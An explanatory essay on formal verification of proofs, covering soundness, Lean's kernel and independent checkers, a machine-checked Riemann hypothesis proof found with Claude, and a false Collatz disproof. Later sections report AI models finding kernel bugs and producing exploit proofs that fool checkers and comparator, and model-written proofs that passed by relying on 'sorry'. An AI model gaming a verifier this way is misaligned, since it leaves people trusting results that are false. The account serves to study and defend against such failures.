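# Formal verification of machine reasoning: why a system can be believed valid without being known to be valid

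## What it takes to know that a reasoning procedure is valid

Formal verification means proving, in a language exact enough for a computer to check, that a system meets a precise description of what it should do. Engineers apply it to chips and software, and mathematicians to their own proofs. The practice is about half a century old. Harrison (1995) recounts in *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving* that in 1977 Jutting used AUTOMATH, an early proof-checking system, to check a whole textbook by the mathematician Edmund Landau.

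Any program that draws conclusions from premises is doing machine reasoning, whether it is a theorem prover, a collision-avoidance computer in an aircraft or a language model writing out an argument. Such a program can pass every test its builders run and win the trust of experts, and still draw a false conclusion from true premises.

An inference is *valid* if its conclusion is true whenever its premises are all true. Whether the premises are in fact true doesn't matter. *Sound* is a word for whole procedures: a reasoning procedure, or a program that checks proofs, is sound if everything it accepts is valid. (Philosophers often use "sound" for a valid argument with true premises, which is a different thing.)

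Validity and soundness are properties of the reasoning and do not depend on what anyone thinks of it. "Believed" and "known" describe the evidence for validity. A procedure is *believed valid* when people think it is valid because of tests, track record, expert judgement or careful design. It is *known to be valid* when a machine has checked each step of a proof of its validity. This knowledge is always relative to the proof's assumptions and to a *trusted base*, meaning everything that must be correct for the checked proof to mean what it appears to mean: the checking program, the compiler, the hardware, the axioms and the formal statement itself.

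Mathematicians have long made roughly this distinction between belief and knowledge. In *When is a computer proof a proof?*, Paulson (2023) gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open at the time. Extensive calculations suggested that it was true, but nobody accepted them as a proof.

### A calculus of three rules

A very small logic is enough to show the difference. Its formulas consist of letters (P, Q and so on) and an arrow, read "if … then". An assignment makes each letter true or false. The formula A→B is false when A is true and B is false, and true in the other three cases. There are three rules for writing down lines, where A, B and C stand for any formulas:

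1. Write any formula of the form A→(B→A).
2. Write any formula of the form (A→(B→C))→((A→B)→(A→C)).
3. If A→B and A are both on earlier lines, write B.

A derivation is a finite list of lines, each of which follows one of these rules. Here is a derivation of P→P:

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (P→((P→P)→P))→((P→(P→P))→(P→P)) | rule 2 |
| 2 | P→((P→P)→P) | rule 1 |
| 3 | (P→(P→P))→(P→P) | rule 3, lines 1 and 2 |
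| 4 | P→(P→P) | rule 1 |
| 5 | P→P | rule 3, lines 3 and 4 |

The soundness theorem for this calculus is that every derivable formula is true under every assignment of truth values. The proof is by induction on the length of the derivation. Let the assignment be arbitrary but fixed, and suppose that all the lines before a given line are true under it. (For the first line there is nothing to suppose.) The given line came from one of the three rules.

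- Rule 1: for A→(B→A) to be false, A would have to be true and B→A false. But B→A is false only if A is false, so this cannot happen.
- Rule 2: for the formula to be false, A→(B→C) and A→B would have to be true and A→C false. Then A is true and C is false. Since A and A→B are true, B is true. Since A and A→(B→C) are true, B→C is true, and so C is true after all, which is a contradiction.
- Rule 3: A→B and A stand on earlier lines, so both are true. An arrow with a true left side is true only if its right side is true, so B is true.

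The line is therefore true, and by the same reasoning so is every line after it. The argument works for any assignment, so the theorem is true under all of them. The University of Waterloo's *Soundness for Propositional Logic* uses the same induction on line numbers for a fuller system. Meyer (2017), in lecture slides for an MIT course, states the general result that if the axioms are valid and the rules are sound, every provable formula is valid.

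This argument covers infinitely many derivations without requiring anyone to inspect them. A reader who has followed it has good reason to believe the calculus sound. For the calculus to be *known* to be sound, in the sense above, a machine has to check the argument too. *Formalizing Axiomatic Systems for Propositional Logic in Isabelle* describes such checks for small calculi of the same family, in which the proof assistant Isabelle carries out almost all of the proof. Relying on these checks still requires trusting Isabelle.

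### A bad rule that passes its tests

A fourth rule could allow us to infer P from P→Q and Q, where P and Q can again be any formulas. To check the rule, we try the four assignments of truth values to P and Q.

| P | Q | P→Q | Both premises true? | Conclusion P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | yes | true |
| true | false | false | no | true |
| false | true | true | yes | **false** |
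| false | false | true | no | false |

The rule fails only in the third row, but that one failure lets the calculus prove any formula X. Let T be the formula P→(P→P), which rule 1 gives. Rule 1 also gives T→(X→T), and rule 3 then gives X→T. From X→T and T, the bad rule derives X. This four-line proof works even when X is the single letter Q, which is false under half of all assignments. In a richer logic, the same steps would give an accepted proof of False, which is a contradiction.

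Suppose an engineer tests the rule instead of trying to prove it sound. Let P be "there is a fire" and Q "the alarm is ringing", in a building where every fire sets off the alarm. The rule infers a fire from a ringing alarm, so it fails only on days with a false alarm. If 1 day in 10,000 has a false alarm and the engineer tests the rule on 1,000 days picked at random, the chance that this invalid rule passes every test is 0.9999 to the power 1,000, or about 0.90.

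The engineer can use the perfect score to put an upper bound on the failure rate. Statisticians call the method the rule of three: if n independent tests produce no failure, the failure rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The bound comes from solving (1−p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the failure rate p. At any higher rate, all n tests would pass less than 5% of the time. Hanley stated the rule for medicine in 1983 in "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?", and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons who might mistake a clean record for safety. For the fire alarm, 1,000 clean tests put the rate below 0.3%, which is correct but thirty times the true rate of 1 in 10,000. Lowering the bound to the true rate would take about 30,000 clean tests, and no number of tests would lower it to zero.

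The bound also holds only for cases drawn the way the tests were, so it no longer applies if the alarm is moved to a kitchen with a bad toaster. The problem is worse with a program that searches for proofs, because it tries the rules in whatever combination reaches the goal. It may well find the four-line derivation above within seconds, however rare false alarms are in the building.

Harrison writes that developers of theorem provers are tempted to keep adding "obviously sound" extensions, which experience shows are often unsound.

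### How a machine checks a proof

A *proof assistant* is a system in which people, and now AI models, write formal proofs. The best-known ones are Lean, Rocq, Isabelle and HOL4. A proof assistant is a large piece of software with its own notation, libraries and *tactics*, which are small programs that search for proof steps so that the user doesn't have to write them out. Its soundness depends on the *kernel*, the small part that checks the proofs. Bugs in a tactic don't affect soundness, because a correct kernel rejects any invalid proof the tactic produces. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, by the developer ammkrn, uses the usual name for this design, the de Bruijn criterion, which requires that however complicated the search, the result is a proof in a small language that a small program can check.

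Here is a short proof in Lean, adapted from an example in *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026). It shows that if x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ≤ z + 1.

```
theorem two_steps (x y z : Nat) (h : x ≤ y) (k : y ≤ z) : x ≤ z + 1 := by
  have m : x ≤ z := Nat.le_trans h k
  exact Nat.le_succ_of_le m
```

Lean first turns these lines into a single expression, the proof term, in the kernel's language. In that language, every statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. The kernel therefore checks a proof by working out the type of the proof term and comparing it with the stated theorem.

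The kernel checks the proof from the inside out. `Nat.le_trans` is a theorem it has already checked, which takes proofs of a ≤ b and b ≤ c and yields a proof of a ≤ c. Here `h` has type x ≤ y and `k` has type y ≤ z. The middle terms match, so `Nat.le_trans h k` has type x ≤ z, which is the type declared for `m` on the second line. `Nat.le_succ_of_le` turns a proof of a ≤ b into a proof of a ≤ b + 1, so applying it to `m` gives x ≤ z + 1. That is the stated theorem, so the kernel accepts the proof. It would have rejected `Nat.le_trans k h`, because the second proof would have to begin with z and `h` begins with x. The check does not depend on whether the claim is plausible or who wrote the proof.

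Isabelle and HOL4 achieve the same result with a different method, which dates from Edinburgh LCF in the mid-1970s. In this method, a theorem is a protected type of data, and the programming language lets only the functions for the primitive rules create it. HOL has eight such rules, by Harrison's count. Users can program any shortcut on top of these rules, and a faulty one may fail but cannot produce a false theorem.

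Checking a derivation is easier than finding one because the checker has no choices to make. In the derivation of P→P, line 1 can be checked by comparing it with the pattern of rule 2. To find that line, somebody had to pick the right three formulas out of infinitely many, and the reason for the choice doesn't become visible until line 5. Nobody knows a quick general way to decide whether a propositional formula is true under every assignment. Known proof systems do no better in general than writing out the whole truth table, as Meyer notes, and the table doubles in size with each new letter. The work of checking a given derivation depends instead on its length and on how much computing each step takes.

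Checking a proof can still be a lot of work. The longest proof that Paulson mentions, of a result about Pythagorean triples, takes up 200 terabytes. But checking ordinary mathematics is manageable. On the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test bench for programs that check Lean proofs, the official kernel takes about 34 minutes of processor time to check mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

The kernel is itself a program, and programs have bugs. One defence is an *independent checker*, a separately written program that re-checks proofs exported from the proof assistant. For Lean there is nanoda, written in Rust, among many others. A false proof then has to get past two programs with different authors, which is much less likely if their mistakes are unrelated. They may not be unrelated. Lean4Lean, a second checker for Lean, derives directly from the official kernel's code and so probably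 shares some of its bugs, according to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* page. (In the case of a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, two checkers accepted the same bad proof.)

In late November 2026 the arena listed 36 checker entries and ran them on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Eleven entries, including the official kernel, got every answer right. This is good evidence, but not proof. People chose the test cases as traps instead of drawing them at random, so the rule of three can't be used to bound the checkers' error rates. The alternative is to prove properties of the checker. Carneiro, the author of Lean4Lean, has proved parts of the kernel correct, and the work has already uncovered one soundness bug.

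### Pollack's two questions

Suppose someone gives you computer files and says they contain a machine-checked proof of Fermat's last theorem. In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) asks what would entitle you to believe the theorem. He splits the problem into whether the files contain a derivation in the stated formal system and whether what it proves is Fermat's last theorem.

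You can use a machine to answer the first question, but then you have to trust the machine. Pollack's remedy is to write out the full derivation and run it through a very simple checker, one that does no searching and is short enough to read and understand. You believe the proof because you understand the program that checked it. The program's length matters a great deal. Pollack reports J Moore's remark that for years the code of NQTHM, an older prover, was longer than all the proofs it had checked, so anyone who wanted to believe those proofs would have done better to read them.

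In the best-known objection, from 1979, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem gradually, by discussing it, reusing it and failing to refute it, whereas they can only take a machine-checked proof on blind faith or disbelieve it. Pollack agrees that trust in a theorem grows this way, but argues that confidence in a machine-checked proof can also grow, because different people can re-check the same derivation with different programs. He seems to be right, and the arena, with its 36 entries, is roughly the institution he had in mind.

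His aim was to reduce belief in a machine-checked proof to the same issues as belief in an ordinary one, but he thinks he falls short. The checker depends on a compiler, an operating system and a processor, all too complex to understand by reading. Verifying them would produce another enormous proof, and believing that proof would require a checker one already trusts. Candle, a proof checker with a machine-checked proof of its own soundness, reduces this circularity, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out removing it completely. The claim that a chip behaves as its formal model predicts is also a claim of physics, which rests on experiment, so the answer to the first question depends on empirical facts about machines.

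A natural reply is that a mathematician who reads a proof also relies on a physical object, the brain. Pollack answers that ordinary mathematics doesn't rest on any *theory* of the brain, whereas trust in a chip does rest on a theory of chips. He admits that it is paradoxical to hold indirect belief to a higher standard than direct belief. In practice the concession matters little. Pollack finds it incredible that unrelated computers would all make the same error and accept the same false proof. He worries more about a bug in the checking program, because it would affect every computer that runs the program.

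No machine can determine whether a formal statement matches the informal claim it is meant to express, because the meaning of a claim such as "Fermat's last theorem" is in people's heads and in books. A person has to judge the match. If they trust the checker, they can skip the proof and read only the statement, the definitions it depends on directly or indirectly, and any assumptions left open. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a project that divided the labour this way. An AI assistant wrote the Lean code, and the authors reviewed the statements and how well these matched their original results.

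People get this part wrong even though it is small. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that a definition can differ from the intended one, or that the conditions can be impossible to meet, so that the theorem is true but applies to nothing. For example, "Every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square" is true because there are no such primes, and Lean would accept a proof of it. A proof can also depend on open assumptions, since Lean's placeholder `sorry` lets an author assume a result and prove it later. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites an audit that rejected 19 of 44 model-written proofs, all of which had compiled, because they relied on `sorry`.

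Lean can print the axioms behind a theorem, which reveals any placeholder left in the proof. It also reveals proofs that rely on running compiled code. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) warns that such proofs require trusting the compiler as well. Lean's reference manual recommends a stricter routine for proofs whose author may be trying to cheat, and it includes unreviewed AI output in that category. A trusted person writes the statement in a separate file. A tool called comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and checks that it proves exactly that statement using only permitted axioms. Comparator can also pass the proof to several kernels.

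Even then, according to the manual, a user still has to believe that Lean's logic is sound, that comparator works and its sandbox is secure, that no single bug affects all the kernels at once, and that the trusted statement contains no mistakes. Adding kernels makes a shared bug less likely, but it can't catch a mistake in the statement, since every kernel would check the same wrong theorem.

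## The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis had been open since 1859. He released a four-page note and a Lean library of about 17 million lines, but no paper setting out the argument. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), although nobody, including Alpöge, had read all of it.

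The work had taken about six weeks. Head Topics' Japanese summary of Alpöge's note, *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, says that he began in earnest on 6 October, the breakthrough came on 15 November, and a proof of a more general hypothesis followed a day later. Alpöge chose the lines of attack, but he writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", in a passage quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

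### A statement short enough to read

The Riemann hypothesis concerns where the zeta function is zero. For a complex number s with real part greater than 1, ζ(s) is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and there is exactly one way to extend this function to all other complex numbers except 1 while keeping it differentiable. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part ½.

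These zeros determine how far the primes stray from their average spacing. There are 455,052,511 primes below 10 billion, and the standard formula for estimating this count, the logarithmic integral, is too high by about 3,100. If the hypothesis is true, the error at that point must be less than about 92,000, and for larger numbers it can never be much more than the number's square root.

Mathlib's formal version fits on one line. Here it is in pieces:

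| Lean | In words |
|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number s, |
| `(_ : riemannZeta s = 0)` | if ζ(s) = 0 |
| `(_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1))` | and s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on |
| `(_ : s ≠ 1)` | and s is not 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is ½. |

The `n + 1` is there because the natural numbers in Lean start at 0, and n = 0 has to give −2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must return something for every input, so mathlib assigns it one. The condition `s ≠ 1` ensures that this choice can't affect the theorem.

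A sceptical reader still has to check that `riemannZeta` is the Riemann zeta function. They could trace its definition through mathlib, but two theorems already proved there are enough. The first shows that the function equals the infinite sum wherever the real part of s is greater than 1, and the second that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, so `riemannZeta` must be the right one. The formal statement of the hypothesis also predates the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described adding the statement to mathlib, along with the theory of the function, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. They used that theory to prove a classical theorem of Dirichlet about primes, which would probably have been harder with a badly wrong definition.

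According to pengowray's online map of the library, *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, two short files contain all of the library's claims and the other 175,185 contain the proof. Together, the files have 17,374,215 lines. Someone who read one line per second for eight hours every day would need about 20 months to finish, and would understand very little at that speed.

### Four separate ways to go wrong

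The certifiers worked through four questions from *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had posted on his blog, Xena, nine days earlier. He wrote the questions for anyone faced with the claim that Lean has checked a proof, particularly one written by an AI.

The formal statement has to express the Riemann hypothesis correctly. Suppose it mistakenly covered only zeros with real part greater than 1. The zeta function has no zeros there, so the statement would be vacuously true. A short proof of it would compile, match the statement and be valid, but the Riemann hypothesis would still be open. Buzzard gives the example of a version of Fermat's last theorem that fails to exclude 0, which Lean counts as a natural number. That statement compiles but is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. For the Riemann hypothesis, the certifiers relied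 on mathlib's definition, which experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted.

*Does the code compile?* If a file is missing or the library builds only on its author's computer, nobody else can check the proof, even if the statement is right and the argument is good. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines on Fermat's last theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the work until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which it compiled. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's library within a day, and all got the same file when they exported the proof.

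Lean code can compile and be valid without proving the main theorem of the paper it accompanies. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in around 38 of these the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said that the file proved the conjecture.

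A file somewhere in a library of 17 million lines could also give a familiar name a new meaning. The Lean community therefore wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only mathlib. Two tools, comparator and a checker called con-leche, compared this file with Alpöge's theorem, and the statements matched.

*Is the proof valid?* A proof can pass the first three tests and fail this one. In July 2026, a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture did so by exploiting a bug in Lean's kernel. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that it also exploited a different bug in an old version of nanoda. Alpöge's proof was at risk too, because the library compiles with Lean 4.33.1, which contains a bug that let Trail of Bits pass off a tiny fake as a proof of Fermat's last theorem. Rechecking the proof with the same version of Lean would not have ruled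 out such an exploit.

### The other checkers

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, began publishing results on the day of the announcement. The table lists the main results as of that evening, from *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

| Checker | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | all 175,187 files, one at a time | accepted |
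| lean4lean | all 175,187 files, one at a time | accepted, five of them only with a higher step limit |
| nanoda | the whole exported proof | accepted in 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche, current version | the whole exported proof | accepted in just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| con-leche and con-ron, older versions | the whole exported proof | declined to judge |

The older versions declined because they didn't support one kind of definition in the proof, not because they had found a mistake. The next day, the certifiers listed con-ron among the successful checkers. Sutherland also found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof contains no hidden `sorry` and doesn't assume the hypothesis under another name.

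The exported proof is a plain data file of 61.6 billion bytes. Checking it is safer than building the library, because building Lean code can run any program the author has put in it, while checking the file runs none of them. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that a rebuild on a machine with no network connection reproduced the file byte for byte.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. This is a reason not to count four acceptances as four times the evidence, especially since lean4lean borrows from the official kernel. Con-leche and con-ron add a different kind of evidence, because each comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. These proofs also address the worry that Lean's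 logic itself is inconsistent, which no number of faithful kernels could detect. Someone who doubts the result now has to doubt set theory, the proofs about these two checkers, or the compilers and machines that ran them.

Sutherland's checks were not entirely independent of the proof's author, because he ran them with Claude Code, a programming tool based on the same family of models that found the proof. This would be a serious weakness if his page were the only evidence, but he published the files with their digital fingerprints and the commands to repeat the checks, so anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can run them. According to Head Topics, he also used the theorem to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, which is a useful test of whether the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis.

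At the University of Waterloo, Michael Rubinstein repeated the checks and found no errors, as Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports.

### Whether anyone knows the theorem

In a 1979 paper, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued against the proposal to prove computer programs correct. In their account, mathematicians come to trust ordinary proofs by discussing and reusing them, but most theorems are ignored. The paper cites an estimate by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam that about 200,000 theorems were being published each year.

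They argued that a formal proof about a program can't earn trust through discussion, because it is too long and dull for anyone to pass on. They imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program into a verifier and comes back hours later to 20,000 lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED". Nobody will lecture on those lines or notice an odd step in them, so the programmer can only take the verdict on faith.

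Alpöge's proof fits that description, at almost a thousand times the length. Nobody checked it by discussing it, but the rest of the episode was highly social. Experts had argued over the formal statement before there was a proof. For years, programmers had been attacking one another's checkers and publishing the bugs. Buzzard's questions were public before the announcement, and strangers compared their copies of the export within hours of it. People examined the parts that were short enough to examine and left the rest to programs they had reason to trust. This falls well short of blind faith, so De Millo, Lipton and Perlis seem to have been right that people would not check long formal proofs by discussing them, but wrong about the consequences.

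They had a second argument, which this case doesn't refute. They said the specification of a real program is often about as long and messy as the program, so a proof that the two agree doesn't tell you much. The Riemann hypothesis avoids this problem because it takes one line to state, but other theorems are harder to state. On Xena, Buzzard discusses a recent machine-checked classification of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He thinks by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that the AI managed to prove it. This reasoning is odd but makes some sense, since a random slip in the definitions would probably have made the classification false.

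A stricter objection applies even to one-line theorems. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but regards this as basically an appeal to authority. He thinks that to know a theorem, he has to study the proof and convince himself. He follows Descartes, who accepted nothing he could still doubt, and the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic. Friedman says Lean automates the sceptic's role, but he considers its certificate a poor substitute for taking on that role himself.

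By this standard, hardly anyone knows Fermat's last theorem either, since most mathematicians who cite it have never worked through Andrew Wiles's proof. They rely on the referees and specialists who have. If they can know the theorem this way, it is hard to see why they couldn't also know a result that has passed several proof checkers. Otherwise, Friedman's objection applies to relying on other people's work in general, not just to relying on machines.

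Referees are also a weaker authority than a proof checker. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reports that twelve referees spent four years on the proof and said they were 99% sure of it. Hales wanted more certainty, so he organised a machine-checked proof. It took about 20 years of human labour and came to 500,000 lines, according to Hales (2026), *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*.

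Most papers get much less scrutiny than that. In a lecture in *Mathematics and AI*, Alper (2025) quotes the Fields medallist Vladimir Voevodsky's remark that hardly anyone checks a hard technical argument in detail if its author is trusted and it resembles arguments known to be correct. Voevodsky was speaking from experience. In 1998 Carlos Simpson argued that a theorem Voevodsky had published with Mikhail Kapranov was false, and Voevodsky did not accept this until 2013. A kernel applies the same checks to every step, regardless of who wrote it or how familiar it looks.

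### Certainty without understanding

A kernel's result doesn't include the ideas a referee would get from reading the proof. ENTER.CO quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt as saying that the formal proof is extremely likely to be correct, but that no human understands it yet. Alpöge admits that it uses methods from outside his field that he hasn't mastered.

Some mathematicians think this misses most of the point of proving things. Abhishek Saha, a number theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told WIRED that knowing a proof exists is different from understanding it (interview reposted by Head Topics as *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*). Understanding, he says, could lead to new conjectures and even new fields. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes a theorem of his own that he knew was true as soon as he thought of it, and whose proof was routine. The hard part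 was sensing that there should be a theorem of that sort and finding the definitions that made it easy to express.

Hales cares most about something else, the consistency of mathematics and its reliability as a support for science. For some uses that is all anyone needs. In 1976 Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime, and Eric Bach later worked out how many trial values it requires: for a 100-digit number, about 106,000. The guarantee that the test never errs depended on the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of relatives of the zeta function, and Alpöge's library proves that too. Someone running the test has no use for the ideas in the proof. (For the test to be known to be valid in the strict sense, a machine would have to check Miller's and Bach's arguments as well.)

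The theorems in the library do not cover Dedekind zeta functions or automorphic L-functions, for which mathematicians conjecture the same pattern of zeros. A mathematician who wants to extend the argument to them has to read the proof to find out why it works.

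## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that two checkers accepted

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar, a computer scientist who had helped to build the verified compiler CakeML, published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. He had produced it in Lean with the help of an AI model, and it contained no `sorry`. Lean's kernel and the independent checker nanoda both accepted it.

The conjecture, which was open at the time, is about a procedure that starts with any whole number above 0. If the number is even, the procedure halves it; if it is odd, the procedure multiplies it by 3 and adds 1. It then repeats this with each result. Starting from 6, the path runs 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Collatz conjectured that every path reaches 1. A disproof must show that some number's path never does, either because it grows without limit or because it enters a loop that doesn't include 1. Computers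 had tried every starting number up to 10²⁰ without finding such a number, which was a reason to be suspicious of Kumar's file.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a small proof of False and reported it to Lean's developers as bug number 14576. Since any statement follows from False, the same trick could also have proved the conjecture. The developers had a fix an hour after the report, according to de Moura's postmortem, and Lean's release notes show that they released a corrected version, 4.32.2, the same day.

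### A definition that lost a part in the copying

The bug was in how the kernel handled *inductive types*, which are types defined by listing every way to make a member. For example, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. The user supplies the list, and the kernel works out the matching induction principle, called the *recursor*, as ammkrn describes in *The Secret Life of Inductive Types*. A mistake here is dangerous because the kernel adds the new type and its recursor to the logic that all later proofs can use.

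An inductive type is *nested* when its definition places it inside another type. A tree might be a node holding a list of trees, so that `Tree` appears inside `List`. The kernel can't check such a definition directly, so it makes a temporary copy of `List` that can hold only trees. It then checks the resulting two ordinary types, which are defined in terms of each other.

Now suppose that the definition uses boxes instead of lists. Let `Box A n` be the type of boxes that contain something of type `A` and have the number `n` on the label. The number appears in the name of the type, but nothing inside the box depends on it. Programmers call this kind of parameter a *phantom*. Here is what happened to it:

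| Stage | Definition |
|---|---|
| What the user submits | A `Tree` is a leaf, or a node made from a `Box Tree 7`. |
| The kernel's temporary version | A `Tree` is a leaf, or a node made from a `TreeBox`. A `TreeBox` contains a `Tree`. |
| What the kernel adds to the logic | A `Tree` is a leaf, or a node made from a `Box Tree 7`. |

The kernel checked the middle version, which no longer contains the 7. This is harmless as long as the missing part really is a number. But a user could put a meaningless expression where the 7 stands, and the kernel would accept the definition without checking that expression. Later steps would then treat the expression as well formed. Kumar's proof used this to derive False.

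Nobody writing Lean in the usual way would have run into this bug, because Lean's front end, which translates a user's text into the kernel's language, checks every argument and would have rejected the bad one. To reach the bug, a proof has to include a small program that builds the definition and passes it directly to the kernel. De Moura calls it an implementation bug rather than a flaw in Lean's theory, which seems right, since the theory requires every argument to have the correct type. The fix made the kernel check the phantom arguments too.

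### Why nanoda accepted it

Nanoda did check the phantom argument and should have rejected the proof at that point, but it had a different bug. The expression in Kumar's proof was a *projection*, which picks out one field of a structured value, such as the year from a date. A projection specifies a structure type, and a checker has to confirm that the value is of that type. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* records that the projection in the proof took a field belonging to one structure from a value of an unrelated structure. The old version of nanoda missed the mismatch because it didn't compare the names of the two structure types.

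| Checker | Checks the phantom argument | Checks the type named in a projection | Kumar's proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel before the fix | no | yes | accepts |
| nanoda before its own fix | yes | no | accepts |
| Either one since its fix | yes | yes | rejects |

Each program had the check that the other lacked. Lean4Lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had ported that part of the code from the kernel.

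Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report, so about four days before Kumar published. An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof on 25 July. It's hard to believe that a proof needing both bugs appeared that week by chance. Kumar thinks it did, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean, has suggested instead that AI models had just become strong enough to find bugs of this kind. In that case, people would start finding old, unrelated bugs in different checkers at about the same time.

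### One in a million, twice

The usual argument for a second checker is that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* put it in November 2026. That was true in the Collatz case, where the two checkers had unrelated bugs, but one proof still got past both.

To see what went wrong with the argument, suppose that each checker wrongly accepts one invalid proof in a million, picked at random, and that their errors are independent. Both will then accept an invalid proof one time in 10¹². This is the chance that an invalid proof passes. What a reader wants to know is the chance that a proof which has passed is invalid, and that also depends on how many valid proofs there are among the candidates. If a fraction r of the candidates is valid and q is the chance of 1 in 10¹², the invalid share of the accepted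 proofs is

(1 − r)q / (r + (1 − r)q).

If r is 1%, about one accepted proof in 10 billion is invalid. If r is 1 in 10¹², half of accepted proofs are invalid. If the Collatz conjecture is true, no disproof is valid, so r is zero and every accepted disproof is invalid, however small q is. The same is true for any false statement that somebody tries hard enough to prove.

The calculation still assumes that candidates arrive at random, whereas a person or AI model searching for a proof changes each attempt in response to the last. When the bugs can be found separately, the work of finding them adds up instead of multiplying. For example, if two locks each open for one key in a million and a single random try must open both, success will take about 10¹² tries, or 32 years at a thousand a second. Working on one lock at a time reduces this to about two million tries, which take a little over half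 an hour.

This only helps the searcher if both bugs fit into the same proof. Bug 14576 made that unusually easy because the official kernel ignored whatever stood in the phantom position, so the searcher could put anything there that the second checker got wrong. The release notes for the fix warn of this, and add that the bug worked even against comparator, which is supposed to stop cheats.

The false disproof may not have been a deliberate cheat. A search that keeps whatever the checker accepts will keep exploits along with proofs, even if nobody wants them. This makes the risk greater for AI-written proofs than for human ones, because a mathematician who stumbled on a gap in the kernel while working on the Collatz conjecture would probably notice that they were no longer doing number theory. Some people had anticipated the problem, as in the LessWrong post *Interactive theorem proving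 is not adversarially robust*.

### A summer of proofs of False

In March 2026 Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, to search proof checkers for soundness bugs. The search produced seven proofs of False in Rocq and others in unofficial checkers for Lean, but none in Lean's official kernel. This was some evidence that the kernel was sound, but it covered only bugs that this model could find. Between 22 July and 21 August Lean's developers fixed a series of soundness bugs in the kernel, several of which people had found with newer models.

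| What the kernel got wrong | Fix released | Role of AI | Effect on other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted some definitions that mention a variable nobody had introduced | 22 July | Patrick Hulin found it with GPT-5.6 Sol | comparator not affected |
| Skipped phantom arguments | 28 July | Kumar produced his proof with AI help | comparator fooled, older nanoda fooled by its own bug |
| Gave answers about equality that depended on earlier questions | 21 August | OpenAI's internal models found it | nanoda rejects the bad proofs |
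| Took some propositions for ordinary data | 21 August | OpenAI's internal models produced an exploit | nanoda fooled |

The first of these bugs matters least. According to Lean's notes on version 4.32.1, a malicious program could use it only while running in the same process as the kernel, where it would already have more direct ways of getting a bad proof accepted. Comparator prevents this by running the two in separate processes. The notes on version 4.33.0, released on 10 August, list twelve changes to the kernel or its surroundings, five of them as fixes for soundness problems, including the two from July. Two of these five problems affected people who used comparator without another checker. Most of the other changes added checks against bugs that nobody had yet found.

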